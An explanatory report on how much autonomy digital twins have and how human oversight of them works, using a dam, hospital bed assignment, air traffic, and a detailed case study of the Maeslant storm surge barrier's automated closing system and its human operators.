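| Capability ladder | What the twin can do | Whether anyone can stop it |
| Human-supervised and human-actuated twins | Whether the twin is able and allowed to act | How closely people check what it recommends |
| Aviation levels | How software and people divide the work | How much time counts as oversight |
| Agency, coupling and model evolution | Where decisions arise, and how the twin and the system shape each other | Whether a person has a veto |

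The four questions don't cover the combined effect of separate decisions. Burr and colleagues cite research on electric cars that each charge when electricity is cheapest. Each car's choice is sensible, but together the cars can create a peak in demand that destabilises the grid. The questions can be answered clearly for each car but not for the peak, because nobody chose it.

### Three hard cases

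If a dam's digital twin selects a water release that goes ahead unless an engineer objects within 30 seconds, the twin makes the decision, because silence is enough for the release to take effect. The dam's owner might describe the release as "human-approved" even if the engineer was on the phone and did not approve it.

This looks like Level 2 on EASA's scale, but the actual level depends on what an engineer can do in half a minute. Noticing that a gauge has jammed may take ten seconds, but checking the rain forecast for a whole valley takes longer. The number of announcements matters too, since forty an hour would take up 20 minutes of it. If the engineer cannot realistically check a release in time, the arrangement is closer to Level 3, regardless of what is written in the manual. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal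 conditions, and warns that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The owner could reverse the default so that the gates stay shut unless the engineer approves. The release would then be the engineer's decision, but the town would not necessarily be safer, because the reservoir may overflow if the engineer is away from the desk.

A bed manager who approves every assignment the twin recommends formally makes every decision. But a record of 300 approvals in a row would not show whether the manager checked each recommendation and agreed with it or clicked "accept" without looking.

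The twin's error rate helps to tell which. If the twin picks a wrong bed 2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 300 assignments contain no errors is only about 0.2%, so the manager has almost certainly approved some bad ones. The manager wasn't necessarily careless, because the errors may have been impossible to spot from the manager's screen. A hospital could also compare how often managers reject good and bad recommendations. If the two rates are the same, approval doesn't separate good assignments from bad ones, and the hospital should supervise the assignments as if the twin had made them.

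Bonagiri and colleagues use a fictional patient, Diego, to describe a similar problem. Diego is receiving care for depression and anxiety, and his clinic uses a twin to simulate how he might respond to a change in treatment, such as involving his family. Clinicians make the decisions, so the twin has little authority, but it may have great influence because they use its predictions. If Diego says that involving his family would harm him and the twin predicts otherwise, the clinicians have to choose between his view and the prediction.

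EASA takes reliance into account for software tools in aviation. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check. The standard it must meet depends on the risk. The same rule would suit hospitals, where a twin whose advice nobody checks needs the same evidence as a twin that acts by itself.

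**An AI agent can use the twin as a tool.** In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) apply EASA's levels to a real example, the twin of the airspace controlled from London. They rate the twin as "arguably" Level 1A, the lower part of Level 1, because it predicts how a proposed instruction would affect traffic. The AI agents they are developing with it fall between Levels 2 and 3. These agents select instructions and carry them out, with some scope for a person to override them.

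These ratings describe what the software is designed to do, since it is currently used for training and development. The twin mostly works with past data, and the team was still developing a live feed, which would carry data in only one direction.

By the four questions, the agent rather than the twin makes the decision. This is correct, but it could mislead anyone who saw only the twin's rating. If an air traffic service used both and the twin wrongly predicted that two aircraft would pass at a safe distance, the agent might steer them closer together. The error would be just as dangerous despite the twin's modest rating.

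The taxonomy of Burr and colleagues has a similar gap. The heart twin counts as a Tool whether a consultant or an AI agent uses it, because agency is external to the twin in both cases. A hospital could therefore replace the consultant with software without changing the twin's classification. It makes more sense to rate the twin and the agent together, along with whoever can stop them.

### How common autonomous twins are

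*Systems of Twinned Systems*, a 2025 review by Adesanya, Castro Silva and colleagues, examined 80 studies of connected twins, such as those in factories where each machine has its own twin. It classed 66 of the 80 (82.5%) as fully autonomous, six as digital shadows, four as human-supervised twins, three as human-actuated twins and one as a digital model.

Most of the 66 existed only as research. Comparing the review's list of autonomous twins with its list of development stages gives this breakdown:

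| Stage of development | Fully autonomous twins |
|---|---|
| Initial work | 16 |
| Proof of concept | 14 |
| Demonstration prototype | 28 |
| Prototype deployed where it would be used | 7 |
| Operational system | 1 |

Of the 66, 58 (88%) had got no further than a demonstration. One of the seven deployed prototypes tests vehicle safety in simulation rather than controlling traffic. Adesanya and colleagues list the only operational system under smart cities, but write elsewhere that no operational system appeared outside manufacturing, so its field is unclear. Only three of the 80 studies evaluated or validated reliability.

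"Fully autonomous" is also a generous label, because the review uses Kritzinger's class of digital twin, which is defined without regard to who selects the action. One of the 66 twins, for example, sends recommendations to drones and uncrewed boats, which keep control of their own missions. This may explain why David and Bork wrote in 2024 that high autonomy is hard to achieve in digital twins, even though David also co-wrote the review.

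The review could understate deployment, however, because it covers only peer-reviewed papers found in a September 2024 search and in the references and citations of those papers. It would miss a chemical company that runs an autonomous twin and publishes nothing about it.

Some people who build twins describe much more manual work. In the interview study *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance, and Operation* (2023), three interviewees had worked on twins with no direct connection to the real system, so people transferred the data by hand. Two said some services still needed a person to act on the information on the screen.

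Autonomy also varies by field. San and colleagues describe twins in engineering and infrastructure, including aerospace and energy, as mainly diagnostic to predictive. Twins in factories and process plants are more autonomous, while those in healthcare are largely descriptive or diagnostic.

Closed-loop insulin delivery, which people with diabetes already use, is an important medical exception, and it is San and colleagues' example of an autonomous twin in medicine. A sensor measures glucose, and software uses the reading to propose and select the insulin dose that a pump delivers. The wearer can stop the system, though usually not while asleep, when automatic dosing may be most useful. Some of these devices might not count as digital twins, because a device without a model of its wearer is closer to a thermostat.

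### The highest stage, or the wrong aim?

San and colleagues put autonomous twins at the top of a scale on which each level builds on the one below. Liu and David also discuss a shift towards fully automated twins, and say that people's trust in twins has to improve first. If they are right, human supervision is temporary and should end once a twin has proved reliable.

There are good reasons to let the twin decide. Software can adjust insulin at three in the morning and monitor a reservoir without getting bored. EASA, a cautious regulator, accepts that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods would not.

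But San and colleagues' own examples don't fit a ladder very well. Process plants act automatically through fixed rules and PID control, neither of which requires a forecast or a ranked list of options, so they didn't have to go through prediction and recommendation first. Weather models forecast extremely well but control nothing. An owner can therefore choose how well a twin predicts its system separately from how much it may do by itself. San and colleagues partly accept this when they say that the right level depends on the goal and that a descriptive or prescriptive twin may already provide substantial value.

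Bordeleau and van den Brand object more fundamentally, arguing that twins that model people should advise rather than control. One practical reason is that a twin can account only for needs that somebody has recorded. If an office worker is unusually sensitive to light and the profile doesn't mention it, a twin that brightens the room automatically could make it unbearable. If the twin only recommended the change, the worker could decline it.

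Yet the paper's own table of services for a smart building includes adjusting lighting, sound and temperature for individuals in advance. A worker who has to ask for dimmer lights every morning may be glad to let the twin do it. It matters, though, that the worker gave the twin this authority and can take it back, which is much easier with a desk lamp than with the temperature of an open-plan office.

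Researchers seem to share some of this caution. Seven of the 80 studies that Adesanya and colleagues reviewed treat people as part of the system, for example where humans and robots work together. In all seven, people supervise the twin or carry out its actions. People have neither role in the other 73. This pattern shows how researchers design such systems, but it rests on only seven studies and doesn't show that the systems work better that way.

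A twin that only gives advice can still cause harm. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that harm can begin before anyone makes a decision, once people trust a model's inferences about someone's mind. Diego's insurer might use the clinic's twin to predict whether he will keep to his treatment. He would then need a way to find out about the prediction and challenge it, even though the twin had never acted on anything.

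Burr and colleagues suggest a compromise that may suit healthcare, in which the twin makes decisions but its coupling to the real system stays loose enough for people to intervene. For example, a twin might set each patient's drug dose once a day, several hours before it is due, so that a nurse would have time to object.

This compromise takes time that some systems don't have. Autonomy is easiest to defend where waiting for a person would cause harm, or where the person would probably make a worse decision than the software. That is the argument for letting a computer decide when to close the gates of the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam.

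## The argument for leaving people out, tested on the Maeslant storm surge barrier

The Maeslant barrier stands on the Nieuwe Waterweg, the canal that links Rotterdam and its port to the North Sea. Its two hollow gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, rest in docks on opposite banks so that ships can pass. In a storm surge, the docks fill with water, motors push the floating gates into the canal, and the gates then fill with water and sink to the bottom. The barrier protects about two million people. The alternative was to strengthen the dikes in Rotterdam and Dordrecht, which would have taken decades of work in historic city centres.

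Since 1997, a computer system called BOS, a Dutch abbreviation for "decision and support system", has decided when to close the barrier. According to CGI, the company that built it, BOS uses readings from weather stations and buoys to predict water levels near Rotterdam and Dordrecht every ten minutes. It starts a closure by itself if it predicts more than 3.0 m at Rotterdam or 2.9 m at Dordrecht, measured from a reference level close to average sea level. Waasdorp (2025) explains in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure* that when the Rhine is high, BOS times the closure for the turn of the tide, which leaves room behind the gates for the river water.

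BOS was built before the term "digital twin" became popular, but it does what a digital twin does. It models one particular stretch of water, updates its predictions with live data and acts on them. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman's *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* describes a prototype for the barrier that its makers do call a digital twin. The prototype replays past closures in 3D and could use pump measurements to predict which pump will fail. It is meant to help staff learn and plan maintenance and, unlike BOS, doesn't make decisions.

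### The case for the computer

CGI says that careful analysis showed manual control would limit the barrier's reliability, and that the ministry therefore decided it was safer to let a computer decide. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A missed closure could be catastrophic.
2. People make the wrong decision about once in every 1,000 times.
3. Software can do better.
4. So software should decide.

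A missed closure could be catastrophic, depending on the storm. In *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on the surge of December 2023, Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024) credit the closure with preventing major disruption along the lower rivers, which is well short of a catastrophe. Closing the barrier also costs millions of euros in lost shipping, according to CGI, and the yearly test described in WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil* stops ships for more than 15 hours. CGI says BOS may wrongly leave the barrier open at most once in 100,000 times, but gives no limit for closing it unnecessarily, so a system that closed it at every high tide would meet the published target even though it would ruin the port.

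The error rate for people is harder to defend. CGI calls it scientifically proven but names no study. Waasdorp takes rates from THERP, a method the nuclear industry uses to estimate human error. They range from 1 in 1,000 for a highly trained operator noticing something simple to 6 in 10 for an untrained one diagnosing a complex fault. CGI's figure is at the low end of this range, which seems to make the case against people even stronger.

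But these are rates for single tasks. A decision to close the barrier takes most of a day, and a team that keeps checking the forecast can correct an earlier mistake. Waasdorp asked four experts how much various problems would add to the risk of the barrier failing to close. One gave negative numbers for human decisions, meaning that people make closure more reliable.

### Whether the software is better

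CGI could not test BOS thoroughly enough to prove that it met the target of 1 in 100,000, because the tests would have taken at least 2,000 years. It instead bases its confidence on how it built the system, with more than 2,500 pages of technical requirements, design and code inspections, and two fault-tolerant computers. It now puts reliability per operation at more than 99.995%, or fewer than one failure in 20,000 operations. That limit allows five times as many failures as the target, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. One failure in 20,000 would still be 20 times better than a person who errs once in 1,000 decisions.

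Part of the evidence comes from formal verification, in which engineers describe a system in mathematical language and use software to check that it always has certain properties. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for BOS. Its developers specified its behaviour in a formal language called Z, and programmers then wrote the code from that specification by informal means. Some years later, other researchers compared the code with the specification for one component, which determines whether the water will get too high, and found discrepancies. These were not necessarily dangerous, but the whole decision depends on that component.

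Beers and colleagues modelled BESW, the system that takes orders from BOS and controls the pumps, valves and dock doors. They checked 40 properties, such as the rule that the process of opening a dock door finishes only when at least two switches show the door open. Thirty-six held immediately. Most of the rest held after the researchers refined the properties or the model, and one was fundamentally wrong. They also found an error in the design document that could let the system switch on more pumps than the power supply allowed if others broke down.

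That is useful to know before replacing the software, as Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, plans to do. The model used in the check covered only some water levels and not every combination of broken pumps and valves. A more fundamental limit is that this kind of proof shows only that software follows its rules. BOS could follow every rule and still leave the barrier open because the wind forecast was wrong.

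### Where the barrier is most likely to fail

Dutch law allows the barrier to fail at most once in 100 requests to close. The target for wrong decisions by BOS is a thousandth of that, so even a perfect decision-maker would do little to reduce the overall risk of failure.

Suppose the gates, pumps and control equipment fail in 1 closure out of 100. If a person who errs once in 1,000 decisions decides when to close the gates, the total risk is 1.10%. If BOS decides and meets its target, the total is 1.00%. Replacing the person removes about 9% of the risk. That is worthwhile with two million people living behind the gates, but spending the money on pumps might do more good.

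Rijkswaterstaat estimates the total probability that the barrier won't close with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can combine. Waasdorp found that the dominant path to failure in this diagram is the software that controls the dock doors, not BOS. The estimate for the dock door software comes from an outdated method, and when Waasdorp assumed that the software was one class more reliable, a particular motherboard became the recurring weak point. Software may well be better than people at deciding to close the barrier, but the most likely reason for the barrier not closing is still a failure in the software that controls the dock doors.

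The fault tree alone gives a 7% chance of failure per closure request, seven times the legal limit. Rijkswaterstaat then accounts for planned human rescues, in which operators follow set procedures after a system fails. By this calculation, the barrier needs people to meet the legal limit, even though it is famous for leaving them out. Operators would have to rescue at least six of every seven failed closures to bring the chance of failure down to 1%.

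Nobody has verified that the operators are that good. The assumed error rates come from THERP, a method for predicting human error, not from measuring the performance of staff at the barrier. When Waasdorp varied the assumed level of training, the barrier's overall chance of failure ranged from 0.4% with highly trained operators to 9% with badly trained ones.

Waasdorp concludes that events missing from the official analysis could raise the estimated risk about tenfold or cut it by up to half, and stresses that these results are only indicative. The thesis also gives a total of more than 30%, which deserves even less weight because its formula counts the original 1% risk again for every event on the experts' list. The formula would give about 30% even if none of those events added any risk.

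Rijkswaterstaat (2025) reported that the Maeslant barrier did not meet its requirements in 2024, and that it had fixed the most urgent problems that September. In EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), Rijkswaterstaat's adviser Harold van Waveren says that two of the country's six storm surge barriers fell short of the legal requirements in 2025, without saying which. He calls software the biggest risk, but adds that staff can ignore it and close a barrier by hand.

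### What a human backup is worth

The value of that backup depends on whether the problem that stops the machine also stops the people. The calculation is short:

total failure rate = m × (s + (1 − s) × r)

Here m is the machine's failure rate, s is the share of machine failures that also make a rescue impossible, and r is how often people fail at rescues that are still possible. Suppose the machine fails 1 time in 100 and people fail at 1 in 10 of those rescues. If the failures are independent, s is zero and the barrier fails to close 1 time in 1,000. If half of the machine's failures also make a rescue impossible, the rate is 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1 in 182.

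| Machine failures that also disable the rescue | Total, if people fail at 1 in 10 other rescues | Total, if people never fail at other rescues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | Never fails |
| 10% | 1 in 526 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 182 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When half the failures are shared, perfect operators reduce the chance of failure only from 1 in 182 to 1 in 200. Cutting shared failures to 10% of the total reduces it to 1 in 526 with the same imperfect operators. Likewise, if more than one in seven of the failures in the fault tree's 7% also ruled out a rescue, no amount of training would bring the barrier within the legal limit.

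Switching off BOS works against a software fault, but closing the barrier by hand still requires working gates, doors and pumps. Waasdorp mentions a pump that nobody tested after maintenance, and its fault was discovered only when the pump was needed. Storm damage could also prevent both automatic and manual closure. If a gate broke during one closure, neither BOS nor its operators could close it for another storm soon afterwards. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) estimates that two closures will fall within the same month about once in 150 years.

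A backup can also do harm. The team at the barrier may step in if BOS seems about to make a wrong decision, which presumably includes stopping a closure. In the case where failures are independent and people fail at 1 rescue in 10, the total failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If people also wrongly stopped 1 in 1,000 of the closures that would otherwise have worked, that rate would double to about 1 in 500. It should therefore be easier for the team to start a closure than to cancel one.

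None of this is a reason to take the decision away from BOS. The argument gives good support for letting software start a closure without waiting for permission, but none for removing the operators, and Rijkswaterstaat has kept them. According to its *Maeslant Barrier*, a team is always on hand when Rijkswaterstaat expects flooding, to monitor the closure and intervene if necessary.

### People first at the Eastern Scheldt

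The same agency made the opposite choice for the Eastern Scheldt barrier, further south. Rijkswaterstaat's *Het beslissysteem van de stormvloedkering Oosterschelde* (1986) describes a team of people who decide when to close the barrier, with a computer system that assists and checks them. If they fail to close it and the water gets too high, an automatic emergency system closes it.

In the simple calculation, whether people or the automatic system acts first makes no difference, because a tenth of a hundredth is the same as a hundredth of a tenth. The Eastern Scheldt design has two other advantages. Its emergency system bypasses the central computer that carries out the team's orders, so a fault in that computer need not disable both. The emergency system also responds to high water, so it can still act if a bad forecast has misled the team.

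This design would be harder to copy at Rotterdam. The port gets two hours to stop shipping near the barrier, and the gates then need well over an hour to move out and sink. A backup that waited for dangerously high water might start too late. The Eastern Scheldt team also gets more practice. In January 2018, when the Maeslant barrier closed in a real storm for only the second time, Dutch Water Sector reported the Eastern Scheldt barrier's 27th closure.

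### The storm of December 2023

In 2018, Rijkswaterstaat lowered the closing level to 2.6 m to test the barrier in a storm. The first automatic closure at the normal level came on 21 December 2023, during storm Pia, 26 years after the barrier opened.

In Zijderveld and colleagues' timeline, BOS paged the operating team at about 01:00, with the closure expected at 20:10. The team was in place two hours later. The port received a warning at 12:10 and a request to stop shipping at 16:30. The gates began to move out at 20:10, as planned, and both were on the bottom by about 21:30. BOS controlled the whole closure, and the team found no reason to step in.

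By the test of who selects the action, BOS made this decision, but people had about 19 hours to stop it, while the fictional dam engineer had only 30 seconds. If a dock door had jammed at 20:00, people would have had far less time than 19 hours.

The night is better evidence that the machinery works than that the computer's judgment is good. A team of human forecasters issued the official forecast for Rotterdam at 10:00. It was exactly 3.00 m, and BOS closes the barrier only above that level. People given the same forecast might well have closed it too. We can't tell whether they would have been right from the 2.44 m that Rotterdam reached, because the barrier was shut. The water at Hoek van Holland, on the seaward side, rose to 3.13 m, three centimetres above the forecast there, so the closure was at least reasonable. A single success also provides little evidence about a failure rate of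 1 in 100.

At the Eastern Scheldt that night, people had a harder decision to make, which was when to reopen the barrier. Deciding to close it was easy, because an automatic message at 10:11 predicted a peak of 3.20 m, well above the closing level. But the gates can open only when the sea is lower than the water inside, and for a long time the team did not know whether low tide would be low enough or the barrier would have to stay shut through a second high water. The sea eventually dropped just far enough for the gates to open.

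The Maeslant team disbanded at about 06:00 the next morning. It had supervised BOS for some 27 hours without having to correct it once.

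## What human oversight needs in order to work

The Maeslant team's 27 hours without a correction are as hard to interpret as the bed manager's 300 approvals in a row. To judge how well the team supervised BOS, you would need to know what the team could see, how much time it had, and what it was allowed to do.

Human oversight means that people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the harm it might cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to give particular people the job and train them for it. A nurse who happens to notice a bad bed assignment may prevent harm, but the hospital can't count on that.

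### Four kinds of oversight

People can approve each of a digital twin's actions, watch it and stop it if necessary, set limits in advance, or review its decisions afterwards.

| Kind of oversight | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A bad action that looks wrong beforehand | Actions the twin should have proposed but didn't |
| Supervising with a power to stop | Trouble that builds up over several actions | Sudden or irreversible harm |
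| Setting limits in advance | Any action outside the limits, at any speed | Bad actions inside the limits |
| Reviewing afterwards | Patterns across many decisions | The first cases, which have already done harm |

Missing recommendations are easy to overlook. If the reservoir's twin fails to predict a storm, the engineer sees no recommendation to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people who work with automation both follow its wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. To catch a missing recommendation, the engineer has to watch the reservoir as well as the twin, and needs permission to open the gates without a recommendation from the twin.

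Reviewing many decisions together can reveal errors that don't show up in any single decision. Suppose a hospital twin sends patients who arrive at night to a worse ward slightly more often than other patients. Each assignment might look reasonable, and only the totals would show the problem. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of review systemic oversight. It uses data from days or weeks of operation and can lead to retraining the model or changing the work around it. They distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. But even a careful review has incomplete evidence, because the hospital can't observe how patients would have fared if they had been placed elsewhere.

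### What an overseer needs

Suppose the twin of a chemical plant orders a pump to fill a tank that is already full. To prevent a spill, the operator must get a sign of the problem that doesn't come from the twin, understand it, have enough time to act on it, have the authority to stop the pump, and expect no penalty for stopping it. Oversight depends on all five conditions. If each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

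Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive a similar list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by asking what it takes to reduce a risk. They say an overseer must have causal power, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control includes staying attentive, which an owner can't guarantee by making it a job requirement.

Operators need information that doesn't come from the twin, but a twin makes such a convenient control screen that they can easily end up without it. If a tank's level sensor sticks at 60%, the twin accepts the reading and shows a tank that is 60% full, along with a sensible-looking plan to add more. An operator who sees the plant only through this screen can't discover the mistake, however experienced they are, and more charts based on the same sensor wouldn't help.

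A short calculation shows why approval is worthless in this situation. Let e be the share of the twin's proposed actions that are wrong, h the share of wrong actions that the operator stops, and f the share of right actions that the operator stops. Among the actions that go ahead, the share that are wrong is:

e × (1 − h) / [e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × (1 − f)]

If the screen looks the same during a fault as in normal operation, the operator can't respond differently. Then h equals f, and the formula reduces to e. Even if the operator thinks carefully and rejects a tenth of all actions, the remaining actions will be wrong as often as before.

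A screen can also hide a discrepancy between the model and a sensor. In the reservoir example with the poor gauge, an engineer who sees only the final estimate of 10.04 m doesn't know that the gauge and the model differ by 40 cm, though the software could easily display both numbers. *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a design in which operators can trace a decision back to its input data to find a faulty source. That would help with the reservoir, but less with the stuck sensor if the model also predicts 60%. In that case, the operator needs something like a camera on the tank, a sensor that the twin doesn't use, or a colleague in the yard with a phone.

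Overseers need enough time to notice a problem, check it and act before the harm occurs. Their authority also has to work in practice as well as on paper. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Authority can also be spread too widely. When Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system, they found that giving two people formal responsibility risked leaving it unclear who had to act.

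Penalties for intervening are rarely official. Sterz and colleagues point out that operators who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass if they expect to struggle to explain the override. Targets that reward quick acceptance have a similar effect. An owner could reduce the imbalance by also asking operators to explain a random sample of their approvals. People in badly designed jobs may instead override outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore applies research on job design to oversight, and argues that people who find the role meaningful are more likely to do it well.

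### What experiments show about overseers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

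The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All of them could see the image itself, so independent information, though necessary for oversight, is not sufficient.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) found much better performance. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. In each of six cases, the physician chose doses for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw a recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. The physician then said whether they would stop a machine that was about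 to carry out the recommendation.

The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the 152 safe ones. If 2% of a twin's actions were wrong and its operators stopped actions at the same rates, the formula above gives an error rate of about 0.5% among the actions that went ahead. That is a large improvement, but the operators would also have blocked more than a quarter of the good actions.

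Several differences might explain the gap between the two experiments. Festor's physicians had to commit to a dose before they saw the advice, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which the researchers say could have inflated the stopping rate. Eye-tracking suggests that committing to a dose first mattered. Physicians looked at unsafe advice 37% more often than at safe advice, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back more often to the chart and monitor. They may have compared the advice with the dose they already had in mind. If so, asking operators for their own judgment first may help more than adding explanations to the screen.

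Other studies also give very different results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found automation bias in its purest form in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure may have made the errors worse but didn't make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. An owner who only asks operators how much they trust the twin could therefore get a misleading answer.

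*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, though its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Many of the studies that found bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing their own work showed much weaker bias or none. That is encouraging for control rooms, but Dratsch's expert radiologists still showed bias when reading mammograms, so expertise alone doesn't prevent it.

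In most of these experiments, people judge one case after another, but an operator who supervises a reliable twin spends most of the shift waiting. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer on a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A twin that makes 120 decisions per shift and gets one in 1,000 wrong will make an error about once every eight shifts. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. A more reliable twin can therefore make its operator worse at catching the errors that remain.

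When a fault occurs, the operator has to take over. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, handled three faults, and the analysis covered 87 of the participants. One measure was how long they took to switch a failed control from automatic to manual.

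Participants with an AI assistant, which detected the fault and listed the steps to recover, took over faster than those without it in the two simpler scenarios. In the hardest scenario, the reactor's cooling failed, alarms flooded the screen, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague outside could have fixed the fault. The assistant made no significant difference to takeover time or errors in this scenario, where people needed help most. With only 21 people with the assistant and 21 without it, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

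People may also lose the skills they need to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" already pointed out that automation removes an operator's practice and then leaves them the hardest cases. A recent Polish study, also in *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

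That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study was observational. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats a different study as reassuring. The evidence on skill loss is therefore unsettled, but a plant owner could still schedule regular manual practice, which would cost little compared with a failed takeover.

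### How many recommendations one person can check

Suppose a hospital twin makes 120 bed recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and one bed manager has to approve them all. That leaves four minutes for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the manager can check at most 80, even without a break, so at least 40 go through unchecked.

The manager could instead spend four minutes on each of the 120. This is better only if the manager catches more than two thirds of the errors in four minutes that they would catch in six. If the manager can find the errors only by phoning the ward, and four minutes leaves no time to phone, the shorter check may catch none of them.

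If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, a shift contains 2.4 errors on average, and perfect checks of 80 randomly chosen recommendations would catch 1.6 of them. A manager who stopped good and bad recommendations at the same rates as Festor's physicians would catch 1.3 errors and also stop about 23 good recommendations. Finding other beds for those patients would take time that the manager doesn't have.

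| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | The twin stops asking about 40 routine moves, leaving six minutes for each of the rest | Nobody sees an error among the 40 |
| Checking by risk | The manager checks all 30 high-risk moves and 50 of the other 90 | Someone has to know which moves are risky |
| Slower action | Moves can wait, so the manager can catch up after a busy hour | 120 checks still take 12 hours |
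| Tighter limits | The twin can't move anyone out of intensive care by itself | The limits block some good moves |

Amazu and colleagues provide some evidence for reducing alerts. In the scenario with a flood of alarms, participants whose system prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than those without it, although they set the cooling less accurately. In the simpler scenarios, prioritising made no significant difference to errors. Of the 31 comparisons between these two groups, seven were significant, five of them in the alarm flood, whereas chance alone would probably produce one or two. Fewer requests may also keep operators willing to answer. Zhang and colleagues warn that people become annoyed when they have to confirm even trivial decisions.

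The manager can prevent more harm with the same number of checks by checking the riskiest moves first. Suppose all moves are equally likely to be wrong, but an error in one of the 30 high-risk moves does ten times as much harm as an error in any other. Eighty perfect checks chosen at random would prevent 67% of the expected harm, and 80 chosen by risk would prevent 90%.

The benefit depends on who ranks the risks. If the twin does, it may class a high-confidence mistake as routine. Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful method, conformal prediction, in which software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this improved the joint accuracy of people and software. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble old ones, so a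 sudden epidemic could break it. The manager should also check a few routine moves at random.

Acting more slowly helps when recommendations arrive in bursts or when a mistake is hard to reverse, but it doesn't reduce the time needed for checks. Twelve hours of checks still need one and a half managers. A hospital that insists on a proper check of every move should hire the additional half-time manager before buying a better screen. If it can't, the best starting point is to check moves according to risk, with tighter limits on those that could do the most damage.

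### Does required oversight give false comfort?

Many laws and policies, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, now require human oversight. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rely on the unproven assumption that people can do the overseeing. If people can't, the requirement gives agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers shift blame to the operator when something goes wrong.

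If the first part of this argument means that people can never oversee software well, Festor's physicians show that it is too broad. But they had ample time, their own information and a reason to be suspicious. Green's criticism is stronger as a description of ordinary working conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, which is the bed manager's problem. A policy that requires approval but doesn't limit how many cases one person may handle doesn't solve that problem.

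Green proposes institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public should be able to review both. This puts the burden on people who, unlike a bed manager, can hire more staff or refuse to buy the system.

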